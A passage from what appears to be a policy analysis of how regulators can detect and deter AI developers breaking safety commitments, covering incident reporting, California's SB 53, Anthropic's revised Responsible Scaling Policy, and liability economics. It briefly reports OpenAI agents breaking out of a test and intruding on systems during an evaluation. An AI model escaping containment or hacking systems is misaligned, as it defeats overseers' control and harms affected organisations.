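Regulators can also learn what a developer's staff know by requiring the company itself to report. Besides setting a deadline for the first report, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to update the authorities every four weeks until they have resolved a serious incident, and to send a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also watch the press and incident databases for problems with their models, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. In late 2025, before the Commission could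 enforce these duties, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew of the intrusion for at least 29 days before it told Australia. A binding 15-day limit would have brought the warning forward by at least two weeks, and the 48-hour limit Newsom has proposed for California by almost four weeks. Neither limit would have helped if the incident fell below the reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face attack did in California's view.

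Lowering the reporting threshold would bring in near misses, which Brundage and colleagues, drawing on aviation, describe as frequent early warnings of a later failure. It would also bring in many trivial events. If developers filed 1,000 reports a year and each took two days to assess, a regulator would need about nine full-time staff just to assess them. Developers could reduce this work by filing short, standard reports for minor incidents, and the regulator would investigate fully only when several reports pointed to the same problem.

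Developers can also avoid reporting duties by not looking for incidents. OpenAI's request to California in August 2026 would partly address this. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked the state to extend it. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

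The change would cover the stage when the Hugging Face attack happened, but it might not have stopped the attack. OpenAI already had monitoring and let the evaluation continue after an early alert. A duty to monitor would have to specify who must see an alert and how soon they must act on it.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the proposal could become a "moat" around established developers, because newer ones would have to pay for monitoring tools, safety staff and review committees. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

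How much a monitoring rule would shield large companies from competition depends on whom it covers. If monitoring costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 4 percent for one with $500 million, the level at which most of SB 53's duties begin. A start-up with $20 million in sales would have to spend all its revenue. Keeping the $500 million threshold for the new duties would exempt that start-up and answer most of Kimura's objection. But it could also exempt a company with rich investors and few customers, which can still train a very capable model, and whose agents could break out of a test as OpenAI's did.

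## When is something other than detection the limit?

Audits, third-party reports and rewards for whistleblowers can raise the chance of catching a breach, but some promises would fail even if every breach came to light. Catching every breach doesn't help when the fine is smaller than what the developer gains by breaking the promise, or when nobody responds to what inspectors find. It also doesn't help when the developer has openly rewritten the promise, or when the promise is so vague that nobody can say what would break it. And it may not be enough when the harm is larger than the developer could pay for, or when keeping the promise means losing to a rival.

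### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a new capability level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The May 2025 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

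Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research centre GovAI.

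| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Anthropic pauses | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state hackers (roughly SL4) | Required for more capable future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | An escape clause lets Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic starts lower, and does more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
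| Reporting on risk | Mainly a system card for each new model | Also a "Risk Report" on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building a model that could dramatically speed up research. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

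Anthropic's main reason is that one company's restraint may not reduce the total risk. If a careful developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that government action had been slow and that a company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, said the old one had made him feel pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If a model had crossed a high threshold, Anthropic could have been forced to slow down while its competitors kept building. That prospect may have made Anthropic less likely to find that a model had done so, and an outsider would have struggled to tell a biased judgement from an honest one. Dropping the pause could therefore make Anthropic's risk assessments more honest, but it also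 removes their most important consequence.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, then warmed to it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the open change to a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They also point out that the promise was never unconditional. The 2023 escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the next version covered any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

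Critics reply that the promise was useful even if Anthropic might have found a way out of it. Releasing a model despite a pledge to pause would have caused a scandal, and Williams and Freund accept that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk won't have the same effect. They also report complaints that Anthropic had let the promise look more binding than it was. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily drop such policies once they became inconvenient.

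The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. OpenAI's revised framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and another judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

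Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can compare the old and new policies, so this finding requires less trust in the reviewers than the letter grades do. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its framework required it, which shows that a weakened framework can still restrain a developer.

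### A separate document for SB 53

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it cited its RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and said the RSP would remain voluntary. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so departing from the RSP doesn't by itself violate that requirement.

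Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the RSP. She writes that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. However, the framework does cover hacking and nuclear and radiological threats, which are not among the risk categories in the new RSP.

Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon their transparency practices "quietly". It made its own February change openly, publishing the new policy with an explanation and a list of past versions. Even if the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could have dropped the pause, because SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks. Keeping the framework in a separate document matters more if Anthropic secretly departs from the RSP in future, because California might then have no broken framework to sue over.

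SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk (California *Business and Professions Code* section 22757.12). A company that broke its voluntary policy while telling the public it was following it could therefore be violating the law.

Detection remains a problem under SB 53 too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

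### When rewriting is cheaper than breaking

Becker's formula compares keeping a promise with breaking it. A developer that can amend the promise has a third choice, with its own cost A: bad publicity, unhappy employees and customers who trust it less. It keeps the promise only if the gain from escaping it, G, is no larger than either cost:

G ≤ p(F + L) and G ≤ A

In the earlier example, a developer could gain $100 million by skipping evaluations and would lose $201 million if caught. If it can't amend its promise, a detection probability of about 50 percent deters it. But if it can amend the promise at a cost of $30 million, it will break the promise when the probability is below about 15 percent, because the expected penalty is then less than $30 million. At higher probabilities it will amend the promise instead, so no detection probability makes it run the evaluations.

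Suppose a regulator raises the probability of detection from 10 to 60 percent, and a developer responds by amending its commitment so that it no longer has to run the promised evaluations. Breaches would disappear from the regulator's records, which it could easily mistake for success, but the developer would still be skipping the evaluations. Studies of whether better detection works should therefore count amendments as well as breaches. If developers respond to closer monitoring by keeping their commitments, detection was the limit, but if they weaken the commitments instead, the limit was their freedom to amend them.

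The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions after version 3.0, all within five months. But a revision can tighten a policy or correct a mistake, and the revisions that matter here are those that remove a duty the developer would soon have had to meet.

Whether better detection would have mattered in Anthropic's case depends on what the company knew in February. It said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. If that is right, even a perfect audit would have found no breach. But if internal records showed that a model had already crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, the amendment would have covered up a breach that better detection could have exposed. There is no public evidence that this happened.

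Openly amending a commitment is also less dangerous than secretly breaching it. In Gan's model of a pause, the violator gains because its rival doesn't know to restart. A developer that announces it will no longer pause gives governments and competitors time to respond. Good detection can push a developer to amend its commitment openly, so it has some value even if the developer abandons the commitment.

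### Promises too vague to break

Some promises are so loosely worded that a developer can avoid them without amending them. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become "significantly more likely". Two honest experts could apply that standard differently to the same model. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a condition that OpenAI itself called ambiguous.

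Missing evidence and vague wording can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both lead to disputes that nobody can settle. To separate them, several independent reviewers could judge whether the developer broke its promise, first from the public documents alone and then with the company's full records. Suppose ten reviewers split five to five at first. If they split nine to one after reading the records, the problem was mostly missing evidence. If they still split five to five, more inspection would be a waste of money until someone rewrote the promise.

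The dispute over Google's Deep Think would probably pass this test, because the records should show which model Google used and when Google evaluated it. The dispute over xAI's coding model probably wouldn't, because everyone already had the score and disagreed only about whether the limit applied.

Anthropic's experience suggests that even a company's own staff can face this problem. It found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A less cautious company could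 have concluded from the same results that the safeguards weren't required, without clearly breaking its commitment.

Putting numbers in a commitment would make breaches easier to prove, but a precise rule can still be wrong. When Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, it argued that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests kept changing. A developer could instead specify in advance who decides, for example by promising to apply the safeguard whenever a named outside panel can't rule out the danger. The panel could update its tests, and anyone could check whether the developer had followed the panel's decision.

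### Harm that no developer could pay for

Fines and lawsuits assume that a company can pay for what it did. Steven Shavell, who later worked with Polinsky on the h/p rule for fines, examined the alternative in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Under liability, a company chooses its own precautions and pays for any harm it causes. Under safety regulation, it has to meet a standard before anyone gets hurt. Shavell argued that the better choice depends on four things:

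- **Knowledge:** if the company understands the risk better than the regulator, liability lets it choose the most sensible precautions.
- **Ability to pay:** if the harm could exceed the company's assets, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit:** if victims can't trace the harm, or it appears many years later, liability again deters too little.
- **Administrative cost:** courts are needed mainly after harm happens, but a regulator has to check everyone all the time.

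The chance of escaping a lawsuit is a detection problem, but a developer's limited ability to pay would matter even if courts traced every harm to its source. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save society ten times its cost.

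A regulator could penalise the missing safeguard itself, as with the substandard chemical tank. If inspections had a 50 percent chance of finding it missing, a penalty of just over $2 billion would be enough, and the developer could afford it.

Real developers may be worth much more than $50 billion. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, but much of a valuation like that depends on expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before the victims collected anything. Money also can't reverse every kind of harm. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford recalls that a dam collapse at Austin, Pennsylvania, in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Lawmakers could not respond this way to a catastrophe that killed everyone.

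Shavell's other criteria are more mixed when applied to AI. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability, though Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds shows how limited that knowledge can be. Regulators can also do damage, and Wildeford gives the example of American environmental review, which has delayed clean energy projects for years. On the other hand, victims might never trace an attack to a stolen model, and there are few enough leading developers for a regulator to check them all. For the most extreme harms, the case for safety regulation seems stronger, but liability may work well for ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that loses customers money. Shavell thought using both was often best.

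Weak detection and a limited ability to pay should affect developers' spending on safety differently. If developers expect to escape blame, they will take too little care over both small and large harms. If they expect to be caught but can't pay for the largest harms, their precautions should increase with the size of the possible harm until that harm equals the most the company could lose, and then level off. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI developers.

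### When rivals cut corners

Competition can increase the gain from a breach. Suppose that skipping a safeguard is worth $20 million to a developer if its rivals keep theirs, but $400 million if a rival skips it too, because customers would otherwise move to the faster company. If being caught costs $201 million, a 10 percent chance of detection deters the breach in the first case, but even certain detection doesn't in the second. A single rival outside the law's reach, perhaps in another country, could therefore stop an otherwise adequate penalty from deterring the developers it covers.

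Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if they were all careful, but each has a reason to cut corners. Jared Kaplan made a similar argument for the new RSP, telling TIME, according to Gallagher, that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Hermle and Leicht trace the pressure back to investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't fund a company whose safety promises reduce its returns.

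Developers don't always give in to this pressure, as OpenAI's pause in September 2026 showed. But that pause was short and followed a public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if a pause might last a year.

To tell competition from weak detection, researchers could follow a developer whose lead changes while the monitoring stays the same. If the developer keeps its promises when it is comfortably ahead and drops them when a rival catches up, competition is the better explanation. Anthropic has come close to saying it will behave this way, since it promises to delay only while it has a clear lead.

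Competitive pressure is partly a detection problem. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on knowing how careful they are. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of them wanted other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. If they meant it, better verification could make a pause possible, because each company could check that the others had stopped. If a developer still refused to pause when it could check this, a lack of verification was not what had held it back. Some companies may see a rival's pause mainly as a chance to overtake it.

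### Are flexible promises still worth having?

Wildeford wrote in February 2025 that voluntary promises were a better start than critics allowed. Airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before governments made many of them law, and AI companies can likewise show which safeguards are practical. Promises can also have legal effects before any statute exists. Courts often consider what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a safeguard that most developers use can become the standard for judging the rest.

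*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the American think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. One of these modest laws is SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysis calls "very light-touch" and "much narrower" than the vetoed SB 1047.

Weaker promises can become law in the same way. If legislators and courts copy industry practice, and four leading developers have loosened their pledges to pause, a pause becomes harder to require. Wildeford himself doubted that AI would allow decades of gradual improvement, as aviation did, and expected stronger measures to be necessary soon. He also warned that companies can withdraw their promises with few consequences. Google, for instance, promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance but had dropped the promise by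 early 2025.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, defends the flexibility of SB 53. As Gallagher summarises his view, AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should take the lead. Anthropic's experience gives this view some support, since a law that copied the company's 2023 thresholds would have locked in rules that Anthropic itself found unclear.

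Gallagher agrees that legislators probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she thinks the companies bound by them shouldn't either. An expert nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission writes American accounting rules, and a company can't loosen them in a bad year. For AI, she points to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal that the government set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Those bodies would need protection from the pressure that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, because developers would prefer the most lenient one.

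Lawmakers could also make flexible rules harder to escape by letting a developer loosen its framework at any time but applying the looser version only to models whose training began after that version was published. The developer could still correct a bad rule for its next model, but it couldn't finish training a dangerous model, find the promised safeguards too expensive, and rewrite the promise before release.
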